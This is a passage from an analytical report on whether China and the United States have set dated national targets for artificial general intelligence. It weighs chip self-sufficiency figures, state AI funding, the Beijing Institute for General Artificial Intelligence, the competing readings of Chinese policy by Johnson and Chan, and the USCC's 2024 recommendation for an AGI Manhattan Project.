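Even this goal has a slightly uncertain deadline. China has said since 2023 that it will land astronauts "before 2030", in Smith's words, but Wang's schedule puts the rehearsal in 2029 and the landing in 2030. A landing in mid-2030 could therefore count as late if "before 2030" is read strictly.

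### The chip target that China missed

A government can set a date, assign an agency and provide a budget, and still miss its goal. The United States once planned to return astronauts to the Moon in 2024, and by late 2026 it was aiming for 2028. China's best-known missed deadline is for the chip self-sufficiency figure linked to the State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015), an industrial plan with goals for 2020 and 2025.

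Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) point out in *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for the USCC, that the 70% target in the Made in China 2025 plan applied to "core basic components and key basic materials" across the whole economy. Chips are presumably among those components, but China could in principle have reached 70% overall with a much lower share for chips. The plan is usually said to have required China to make 70% of its own chips by 2025. Tiffert, writing for the Hoover Institution, lists 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025 as the plan's targets for chips. The Korea Times (2026) also gives 70% by 2025, but attributes it to the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

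The numbers for chips alone come from the *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), by the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, which was led by a vice premier. The roadmap forecast that Chinese-made chips would meet 49% of domestic demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030. The government has called it non-binding, but Blaugher and colleagues treat the forecasts as goals, partly because senior officials endorsed the roadmap in public.

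China fell far short on either reading, though nobody can say exactly how far, because it has not published an official self-sufficiency rate. Outside estimates vary a good deal:

- Blaugher and colleagues give 16.6% for 2020 and expected about 30% by the end of 2025.
- Goldman Sachs estimated about 14% in 2025, according to The Korea Times.
- TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) cites a figure of 33% for 2024, from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which counts the share supplied by Chinese companies.

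All of these estimates are less than half of 70%, so the choice among them does not affect the verdict on that figure. The choice matters more for the roadmap's forecast. The committee put self-sufficiency at 41% in 2015, the year it was writing. If that measured the same thing as the 16.6% for 2020, China's share would have fallen by more than half during five years of heavy investment, which is hardly plausible. The committee probably counted more generously or started from a figure that was much too high. A government that wants a target to be checkable has to specify how it will be measured as well as the number.

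China's state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion by 2024, according to Blaugher and colleagues, so a lack of money does not explain the delay. They blame the dominance of a few foreign companies, the huge cost of entry and closely held intellectual property, with American and allied export controls probably adding to the delay. The spending also produced substantial gains that the headline figure does not show. China's share of world capacity for older, simpler logic chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023.

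NBC Connecticut reports that observers generally see China's targets as a direction rather than a figure due by a set date, so people who follow Chinese industrial policy may find a verdict of "missed" too literal. If so, a future Chinese promise of AGI by some year might also be mainly a direction. It would still be a dated target that rivals would have to take seriously, but the year would be a poor forecast of when AGI would arrive.

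The latest chip target also needs careful attribution. Despite TrendForce's headline, 13 industry executives proposed the goal of 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, after the government made chips a priority in the new five-year plan.

### How much Chinese spending is for AGI

The most often cited figures for Chinese state spending on AGI appear in the debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025. The table adds Alibaba's investment for comparison.

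| Programme | Size | What it covers | Share that can be tied to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI megaproject | About $300 million | Dozens of small research projects | None identifiable |
| Industry ministry's funding call | Projects aiming for clusters of 1,024 GPUs by 2025 | "AGI", as one focus area among several | The "AGI" part, but only by name |
| Bank of China programme | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | The whole AI industry | None identifiable |
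| Alibaba's investment | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years | Cloud computing and AI hardware | Possibly much of it, but this is a company's money |

The megaproject grew out of the 2017 AI plan. ChinaTalk's sceptic says it funded many separate studies, although its name suggests something like the Moon programme. Some of the studies may have been relevant to AGI, but the published total does not show how many. Even if all the money had gone to AGI, the state would have spent about 500 times as much on chips.

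Of the three state programmes, only the ministry's call uses the term AGI for what it funds. It also gives a year and a number of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI models. These figures could easily mislead someone looking for a dated AGI target, because they don't specify anything that AI should be able to do. The number of GPUs was small even then, at about 1% of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building.

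The Bank of China's trillion yuan is the largest sum and the hardest to interpret. The bank, a state-owned commercial lender, offered a mix of equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. Borrowers have to repay loans, and insurance costs the bank money only if something goes wrong, so the total is very different from a research budget of the same size. The money is meant for chips, data and algorithms, as well as robots, drones and other low-altitude aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials.

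ChinaTalk's believer replied that officials from the planning, science and industry ministries attended the launch, and that the bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security and named computing centres as a priority. A large part of the money could therefore go to infrastructure that AGI researchers would want. These facts are good evidence that the state wants a strong AI industry, but they do not show how much of the money is for AGI. The sceptic added that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies, which AGI is not.

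Alibaba has made the clearest link between money and AGI, since its chief executive calls AGI the company's ultimate goal. Its investment shows that much of a country's AGI effort may happen outside the government's budget.

All these figures date from early 2025 or before, so they are only a baseline for what China spends now. Plans for computing power have since become much larger. A cluster of 1,024 advanced GPUs provides very roughly 1 EFLOPS, whereas the industry ministry's national target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS. That target covers all AI computing, so the share for AGI is unknown. The evidence to look for in a 2026 budget or fund would be a separate line for 通用人工智能, not just a larger total for "AI", with a lead ministry and a description of what the money has to produce.

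A government might be serious about AGI and still be unable to name sensible milestones, because nobody has a blueprint for it. Engineers planning a Moon landing know it can be done because Americans did it in 1969, and they can work backwards from the landing to the rocket they need. The other marks are easier to meet, since a government can put a body in charge and fund it without knowing which line of research will work. Even milestones are possible for some distant research goals. Japan's Moonshot programme set them for 2030 on the way to its robots of 2050.

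### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, may be the closest thing China has to a body responsible for AGI. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing's party committee and city government guided its creation, the national science and education ministries backed it, and its partners are Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder and director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision specialist and former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles.

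The institute's mission is basic research towards "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of human beings. Zhu's approach, "small data, big tasks", is to build systems that learn from limited experience, as people do, instead of from vast collections of text. He also thinks AI needs a body, or at least a realistic simulated world to act in.

The Jamestown Foundation calls BIGAI a flagship of a state-backed pursuit of AGI. The ministries' support shows that interest in AGI went beyond one city. That support came almost three years before the Politburo's statement on general AI, so BIGAI cannot have been a response to the statement. BIGAI's scientists may have helped to put the subject on the leaders' agenda, but the launch of ChatGPT is at least as likely to have done so.

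*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) places BIGAI and its two partner universities in one of China's two largest state-funded blocs of AGI research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the other. Both blocs work in Wuhan, where Zhu is chief scientist of an institute that Peking University opened in 2022.

Zhu's group in Wuhan is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which millions of simulated people interact. Its developers say officials could use it to predict the effects of policies, and Zhu has mentioned monitoring crowd movements as one use. According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers also expect the AI to become more general by learning from the life of a real city, and see Wuhan as a trial for the rest of China. City officials could support the project without sharing that expectation, because a working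 simulator would help them run a large city even if AGI never arrived.

Hannas and colleagues go further and call AGI a national goal. They write that the national government shares DeepSeek's aim of building AGI, and in a note they cite DeepSeek's description of itself and CSET's 2023 paper, which interpreted the 2017 plan as announcing an intent to create AGI. Neither source is a new statement by the government.

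Hannas and colleagues have better evidence in a January 2025 guide to AGI research from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic science. The guide invites work on "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks" and on realistic simulations in which AI agents can learn. Hannas and colleagues take the passage on simulations as confirmation that the state backs the Wuhan simulator, although the text they quote does not name it. The guide does show that a national body is funding research under the AGI label that goes well beyond today's products. That supports the rating "research direction" for China, and the meaning of the term is clearer here than in the five-year plan. But a call for research proposals commits the foundation only to paying for studies, and the quoted passages set no date for achieving AGI.

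State support for a laboratory is weak evidence of a national target, because governments fund many kinds of research without promising that it will succeed. Hannas and colleagues note that before Zhu returned to China, his work in California received several grants from the US Department of Defense, including its research agency DARPA. Few people would conclude from those grants that the United States had an AGI target at the time. Beijing helped to set up a whole institute with "general artificial intelligence" in its name, which suggests a more deliberate interest in AGI than funding a professor's projects does, but still without a deadline.

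BIGAI's agreements with its backers would be better evidence of policy than its name. If the city or a ministry required the institute to demonstrate human-level ability by a stated year, and made its funding depend on the result, the body that signed the agreement would have a funded goal with a date, but the national government would not yet have one.

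## Why analysts read the Chinese evidence differently

Analysts who disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI have mostly read the same documents. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, concludes from them that the state has a project to build AGI. Chan, writing in February 2026, concludes that the government wants AI used everywhere and seldom thinks about AGI. The debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 ended in favor of Chan's view. Neither camp claims that Beijing has promised AGI by a stated year, but Johnson comes closer by tying AGI to the AI+ initiative's milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

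### Johnson's case that AGI became a policy goal

According to Johnson, AGI began as a distant research aim in 2017, cities and provinces tried out AGI programmes from 2020, and the central government wrote AGI into national strategy in 2025. He also argues that adoption and frontier research are a single strategy, in which wide use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy and research makes AGI under Chinese control possible. He therefore thinks analysts who call Beijing's policy "application-first" have misunderstood it.

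A government can pursue both AGI and practical applications of AI. A policy focused on using AI in hospitals and factories therefore does not prove indifference to AGI, but it is not evidence of interest either. If analysts count application policies as half of an AGI strategy, hardly any AI policy could be evidence against the theory that the government is pursuing AGI.

The history is easier to check. The table shows which of Johnson's main texts use the disputed Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能.

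| Text | Level | Uses the term? | What Johnson concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | National | Once, for a research topic | AGI was a research target |
| Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo, October 2018 | National | No | The speech presupposed AGI ambitions |
| Beijing's measures, May 2023 | City | Yes | Officials saw AGI as achievable |
| Shanghai's notice, April 2025 | City | Yes | The city had a comprehensive AGI agenda |
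| Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | National | No | Xi tacitly endorsed AGI as attainable |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | National | Not in the passages he quotes | AGI was now part of industrial strategy |
| AI+ initiative, August 2025 | National | No | "Applied AGI" became a modernization benchmark |

The only texts in the table that use the term after 2017 are local. Johnson adds it himself when he interprets the national ones. He acknowledges this for the 2018 speech, in which Xi urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI and make breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. AGI would be a breakthrough of this kind, but a better way of training ordinary models would be one too.

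The weakest step in Johnson's argument is the use of the June 2025 ministry meeting to show that AGI had moved from city policy to national policy. The ministry told officials to coordinate general-purpose large models (通用大模型), which Chinese companies were already selling, with industry-specific models. Johnson treats the phrase as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial policy, apparently because it shares a word with the Chinese term for AGI.

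His wording shows that he is inferring an AGI target from the AI+ initiative. He calls the initiative's capabilities "AGI-adjacent" and writes that the State Council "effectively" made applied AGI a benchmark. Agents and large models may turn out to be steps towards AGI, but the initiative's milestones are for AI adoption.

Johnson oddly leaves out the April 2023 Politburo readout, a national text that does use the term "artificial general intelligence". Including it would have filled part of the gap in his history, although its meaning is unclear.

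There is evidence that the AGI label spread in China. More than 120 companies took part in a "general AI" contest in Inner Mongolia in December 2023, and in 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute opened a centre for AGI software. Central direction could explain this, but so could local officials and institute directors wanting a share of the money and attention that followed ChatGPT.

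In his article, he also predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, agent deployment and model capability. Beijing has since set a computing target, and Chongqing has adopted the national goal for agents. A model capability target would be the closest of the three to an AGI target, but neither the five-year plan nor the ministry's computing target contains one.

### The case that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology

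Chan offers three explanations for why AGI appears so rarely in Chinese policy. People in China are unsure whether today's methods can produce AGI, or how soon. Few of them think the first country to develop it would gain a permanent advantage. And policymakers see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which makes other industries more productive.

His evidence on timing comes mainly from industry. Chinese executives do not offer the short timelines that some American ones do, and a senior DeepSeek researcher, in a rare warning, estimated that AI would take over human work in 10 to 20 years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, describe similar doubts among policy advisers, most of whom they say see current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. Such doubts would explain why officials have not set a date, but officials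 could still want AGI, just as a government can want fusion power for decades without naming a year.

The point about winning is less well supported, because the people Chan quotes don't speak for the government. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. China's leaders have made statements that could support either view. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. But Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's believer dismisses Ding's statement as diplomacy.

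Xi emphasized openness in his keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of conference notes (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Loke reads that emphasis as an implicit rejection of an arms race in which a lead of a few months decides everything. This reading supports Chan's view, and it rests on the words of the top leader rather than those of a company scientist. But Xi was speaking to foreign guests, and Loke had already argued in The Wire China that China was not racing.

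The comparison with electricity has the best support, because it rests on policy. The AI+ initiative closely resembles the "Internet+" initiative of 2015, which also aimed to spread a technology through the economy. ChinaTalk's sceptic also cites two episodes. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, supposedly to discuss that year's Government Work Report, and the report then promoted large models and AI-enabled phones rather than AGI. In 2023, regulators made Baidu wait months to release its chatbot to the public. A government that thought every month mattered would presumably have approved it sooner. The believer replies that caution can come from taking AGI seriously, since people who expect very powerful AI have more reason to fear it.

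ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic in a debate about whether Chinese policymakers were "AGI-pilled", which it defined as believing that AI will probably surpass people in essentially all cognitive areas within years rather than decades. A government could lack that belief and still have an AGI target for 2049, or hold it and set no target, perhaps because it preferred to leave the work to companies. The debate is therefore good evidence about how urgent policymakers thought AGI was in early 2025, but only indirect evidence about their goals.

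### What the March 2026 plan changed

Chan's article came out a month before the five-year plan, which includes a call to "explore development paths for general AI". That wording makes it harder to say that national policy leaves AGI out.

In a later article for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that readers could safely take 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but can no longer do so, because the plan names it in one sentence and general-purpose large models (通用大模型) in the next, as if they were separate things. This supports the stronger reading but doesn't establish how capable general AI would have to be.

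Qian also suggests how the idea reached the drafters. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from systems that see, act and learn in the physical world, so they stress robots and multimodal models more than software that writes its own successor. The fields that the plan names just before general AI fit this view. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who holds such views, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session that Johnson considers a tacit endorsement of AGI. The briefing supports Johnson's reading better than Xi's published remarks do, but it does not show that the Politburo adopted Zheng's goal.

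In Qian's account, state-backed laboratories influence the government. She describes them interpreting the AI+ initiative creatively to justify research they already wanted to do. Johnson sees the same kind of activity as laboratories and companies carrying out the party's strategy. Calls for research proposals could help show who is right, because they would reveal whether a ministry asked for AGI work or scientists proposed it.

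She summarizes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the plan's use of the word "explore". The plan strengthens Johnson's claim that AGI has a place in national policy, but not his claim about 2027, 2030 and 2035, because it doesn't link any of those years to general AI.

### CSET's 850 papers

A 2023 CSET study examined what Chinese scientists publish to test whether their research matched the ambition that CSET had read in the wording of the 2017 plan.

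The researchers listed a dozen areas in which they thought progress might lead to AGI, including memory, common-sense reasoning, planning, embodiment and learning from few examples. They searched academic databases in Chinese and English, mainly for 2018 to 2022, and scored the papers they kept. A paper earned two points if an expert judged it significant and one point each for a leading journal, a national funder, many citations and many downloads. The researchers used papers with three or more points to find other work by the same authors. They then searched by scientist, institute and conference, which brought the collection to 850 papers.

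CSET's team found work in every area on its list, plus 61 papers that discussed AGI in general terms. The collection had more than 2,000 authors, so interest went well beyond a few enthusiasts. CSET also reports that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70% of the total. But 587 is exactly the sum of the five institutions' separate counts, so papers with authors at two of them seem to be counted twice, and the real share is probably lower.

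CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. That conclusion is well supported for Chinese scientists, but the study is weak evidence that the state has made AGI a goal, let alone set a deadline for it.

The researchers were looking for possible precursors of AGI and excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars, drones and facial recognition. They say that the collection does not represent Chinese AI research as a whole. It therefore cannot show how much of China's effort goes towards AGI. Nobody can tell whether 850 papers is a lot without a comparable collection for another country.

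The topics also have ordinary uses. A company that makes warehouse robots needs navigation and planning whether or not anyone builds AGI. CSET itself describes the work as leading to AGI "by design or default", but only work done by design would be evidence of a goal.

CSET compares its results with those of an earlier study of 352 Chinese papers on similar topics, which were published in 2016 on average. Much of this research was evidently under way before the State Council issued its plan in 2017, so the existence of the research is poor evidence that the plan ordered it.

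According to the study, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence gained national status in October 2022 as host of China's only "National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence". This was a national decision to support research under the disputed name, but it set no deadline.

### Could there be a secret programme?

CSET cautions that countries do not normally share their strategic research, so published papers may not show all of it. Public policy documents may also be incomplete, so China could have a classified AGI target even if it has no public one.

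Chan replies that Beijing doesn't treat AGI as a sensitive subject. Company founders talk about it in interviews, local governments put it in policy titles, and in January 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry published a report that discussed it. This is fair evidence that officials are not hiding an interest in AGI. It is weaker evidence that they are not hiding a particular project, because a government can discuss a field openly while concealing its most important work in it.

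An explicit target is a public statement, so public documents can prove that one exists. If someone has searched the places where it would appear and found nothing, that is good reason to conclude that there is no explicit target. But the same search provides almost no evidence about a hidden target, which by definition would not appear in those places.

Other evidence can make a secret programme seem more or less likely, but a small programme is harder to detect than a large one. Twenty theorists in a military institute might leave no trace. A project that trained the world's largest models would need hundreds of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many well-known engineers, and someone would probably notice. A sudden lack of publications can also suggest secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission,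 and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

A secret target would also suit a single laboratory much better than a national campaign. China usually mobilizes the country by having provinces and ministries turn a central goal into their own plans, and officials can't compete to meet a goal they don't know about.

Chan suggests watching three things that Beijing would find hard to hide if it were sprinting towards AGI: chip imports, the centralization of computing power, and a turn from open to closed models. Each is evidence of a sprint only to the extent that it is more likely with a sprint than without one. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of a sprint and then sees something twice as likely with a sprint as without one, that estimate should rise to about 18%. If what they see is equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

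### Chip imports

Training leading models takes a lot of computing power, and Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's. A government in a hurry to build AGI would therefore import every good chip it could get, even if this hurt its own chipmakers. When Chan wrote in February 2026, Beijing was trying to balance imports against support for domestic suppliers.

In November, Beijing was still withholding approval for large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, and about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That is enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips, the size American companies were building in early 2025. The US government had already approved sales to ten Chinese companies, so the remaining obstacle was largely on the Chinese side.

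Beijing has allowed some chip imports. In July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cited analysts who thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping the focus on self-sufficiency. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Officials reportedly wanted companies to train models on the imported chips and run them on Chinese processors. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

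This is the clearest of Chan's three signs against a sprint, but it has other possible explanations. A government that expected a long contest might accept slower progress now in return for chips that Washington could not cut off later. Chinese companies can also get around the shortage. Alvin Wang Graylin reported from the July conference that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips, which Chinese companies reached through partners abroad. Import limits do less harm to Chinese AI development while that route is open. If it closed and Beijing still left the H200s in Hong Kong, the case against a sprint would be much stronger.

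A sprint might also depend less on chips than American companies assume. Researchers who want AI to learn from small amounts of data or from robots would not need 600,000 H200s, at least at first, so chip imports are a good test for only one kind of AGI programme.

### Centralized computing power

Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which works best when they are in one place. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, by one estimate, but had spread them across many small clusters. A state racing to AGI would have reason to bring them together, if necessary by taking over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Chan saw no sign that China was doing this.

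The situation has changed further since February. In April 2026, a top-level decision made a national computing network one of six basic infrastructure networks, alongside those for water and electricity, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). In September, the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The government now knows much better where the country's computing capacity is, which it would need to know before it could take control of that capacity.

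China may also spend a great deal of new money on AI. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, June 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres that would use 80% Chinese technology. Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026) attributes the story to unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. It gives the sum as 2 trillion yuan and says Huawei and state telecoms companies would take part.

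However, connecting data centres is different from concentrating their power on one task, and the network's timetable seems too slow for a race to AGI. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, described three stages in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). About 70% of the country's computing resources are already listed in a shared database. Over the next five years, selected companies are to start coordinating tasks among themselves. Letting users draw on many providers without noticing which one does the work could take another one or two decades.

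The network's national platform also works as a marketplace, with more than 10,000 business customers and over 200 suppliers. It makes spare capacity easier to rent, which spreads computing power among users. Private companies are still building, and 20 of the 30 largest private computing firms have set up in Inner Mongolia. The simplest explanation is that Beijing wants to stop waste and move computing to places with cheap wind and solar power. An order reserving a large part of the network for one laboratory would be hard to explain that way.

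### From open to closed models

Several leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A government that expected AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let rivals download its companies' most advanced models. In February, Chan could point to government support for open models and to companies that were still releasing their best ones.

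Five months later this looked less certain. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited three people who said the commerce ministry had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The talks covered open and closed models. One source said officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

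Yet at the Shanghai conference later that month, laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. He thought both accounts could be true if the laboratories had not been told, if officials disagreed among themselves, or if the planned restrictions were narrower than a general move to closed models.

A draft published on 16 October fits the last of these best. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. Some would be banned from export outright, including technology for generating malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government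 work.

The exemptions matter more for Chan's test. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. That would be compatible with a sprint, because users would not get a copy of the model. The treatment of open models is much harder to reconcile with a sprint. Xinhua quotes the commerce ministry as promising automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source, with approval almost as soon as a company applies. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

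Concern about cybersecurity explains the new controls at least as well as pursuit of AGI does. Chinese officials were reportedly very worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, against China. In June the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Beijing also wants to keep valuable companies at home, and in April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. Even a fully closed model may not reflect state policy, since laboratory leaders described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice.

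The draft is therefore a small move in the direction Chan said to watch. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final list will show whether Beijing has kept the automatic licence for open-source releases. Ending it only for the most capable models would be a considerably stronger sign than the draft.

Chan's list omits state ownership of a company that is trying to build AGI. Graylin reports that DeepSeek, whose founder calls AGI its destination, is now partly state-owned, and that its valuation is based on the expectation of long-term state support. A national AGI effort could begin this way. But he also found central and local governments seeking shares in start-ups generally, and DeepSeek still intends to release its models openly. The terms of the state's investment would be a better indication of whether such an effort has begun than the investment itself.

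### Disagreements about facts and about meaning

The right evidence would settle some of these disputes. Others would continue even if Johnson and Chan could read every Chinese government file, because the two use the word "goal" differently.

| Question in dispute | Fact or meaning? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the five-year plan's drafters mean human-level AI? | Fact | An official explanation that states a level of performance |
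| Do China's leaders expect AGI within a few years? | Fact | Internal records or, less reliably, speeches and sudden changes in spending |
| Did officials ask for AGI research, or did scientists persuade them? | Fact | The dates and terms of funding calls |
| Is there a hidden programme? | Fact | Leaks, intelligence, or unexplained concentrations of chips and researchers |
| Does paying for AGI research amount to adopting AGI as a goal? | Meaning | An agreed definition of a goal |
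| Can a milestone for using AI also be a milestone for AGI? | Mostly meaning | An agreed account of what has to happen by the date |

Johnson uses "goal" to mean a direction in which many parts of a system are moving, whether or not anyone has ordered it. By that definition, a national laboratory, a few city programmes and a line in the five-year plan may be enough to show a goal. Chan asks whether Beijing is focused on AGI and in a hurry to get it, which is a much stricter test. Johnson can therefore answer "yes" and Chan "no" from the same evidence without either being wrong about China.

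A dated AGI target requires a national commitment to achieve AGI and a year for achieving it. This is more than Johnson's sense of the word requires, and it differs from Chan's because a government can set such a target without believing that AGI is close. Johnson's evidence shows neither the commitment nor the date, so the two should agree on this narrower question.

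## The United States: proposals, laws and executive orders

As of early December 2026, none of the American texts sets a year for achieving AGI, although they contain many deadlines and several mention a race or the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. American documents were easier to interpret than Chinese ones because they are written in English, until President Trump signed an order in September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence".

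### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

The most explicit official call for an American AGI programme came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, makes 32 recommendations, calls ten of them the most important, and puts the AGI programme first.

The commissioners wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), recommends giving the executive branch authority to sign broad, multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with funding to match. It also recommends a "DX rating" for the goods that AI developers need. Under American defence rules, suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before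 any others.

This recommendation is closer to a national AGI target than anything in China's central documents. "Acquiring" AGI is a result, and the commissioners proposed funding and a legal tool to achieve it. But they gave no year or intermediate steps. On the scale of six findings, the recommendation is an undated goal, and it is the commission's alone because Congress can ignore the advice.

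The commissioners also define AGI inconsistently. They describe it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then add that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that exactly matched people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so the programme's director would not have known whether to stop at human level or carry on to what most researchers call superintelligence.

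### The evidence about China

When the report came out, one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report contains little evidence for this claim. In nearly 800 pages, the commissioners mention AGI only where they recommend the American programme, and their evidence about China concerns AI in general. They cite the 2017 AI plan, which they summarize as aiming for leadership in AI by 2030, and the first version of the AI+ initiative, from 2024. They also cite heavy spending on chips and a plan to raise China's computing power from 197 to 300 EFLOPS between 2023 and 2025.

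Some of the commissioners' evidence suggests that China was not running a crash programme. They found that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and models. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that the country had too many of them and was wasting computing power. A government running a crash programme would be unlikely to let 50 companies divide up its scarce chips.

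The chapter also contains technical mistakes. The commissioners refer to an OpenAI model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and write that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes suggest that nobody with a technical background checked the chapter, though they have no bearing on what China intends.

Critics compared the recommendation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

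In the commissioners' defence, they received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published. The 2017 plan was also a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed many people's minds about AI.

The commissioners argue that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. That could be a reason to build AGI first even if nobody else were trying, so the recommendation doesn't strictly depend on China racing. This is a better argument than Helberg's claim, but it isn't evidence that China has an AGI target.

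Two years later, Congress has neither set up nor funded the programme. Commissioners Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken were still explaining the idea to Axios (2025) in February 2025. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then the commission's vice chair, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha. He was discussing a new report on data, so he may not have meant to rank the strategy above the AGI programme. The commission issued 30 more recommendations in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia, and these are also advisory. The topics listed for USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include data and the "AI tech stack", the layers of hardware and software that AI runs on.

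### Four texts that govern or bind

Documents that direct the federal government carry more weight than the commission's report. An executive order binds federal agencies, but a later president can revoke it, and it cannot provide money that Congress has not approved.

| Text | Does it mention AGI? | Does it define AGI? | What its deadlines cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | No | It gives no date for winning the "race" |
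| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | No | No | Lists, plans, reviews and a first demonstration of a science platform |
| Defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Section 1535 | Yes | No | Setting up a committee, its report and its expiry |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | No | No | Cyber defence measures, a test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for access |

The only one of the four to mention AGI is the defence act, and its deadlines are for a committee.

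### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is a goal about rank. In a passage excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. By that measure, the United States could win by selling more chips and models than China, whether or not anyone had built AGI.

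The drafters also compare the contest to the space race, but their plan has no equivalent of President Kennedy's 1961 call to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

The Genesis Mission is easier to mistake for an AGI programme, because Trump's order uses the same comparison as the commission's 2024 recommendation. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the order creates a computing platform for scientists. The Energy Department is to combine federal datasets, supercomputers and AI models so that researchers can test ideas and automate experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

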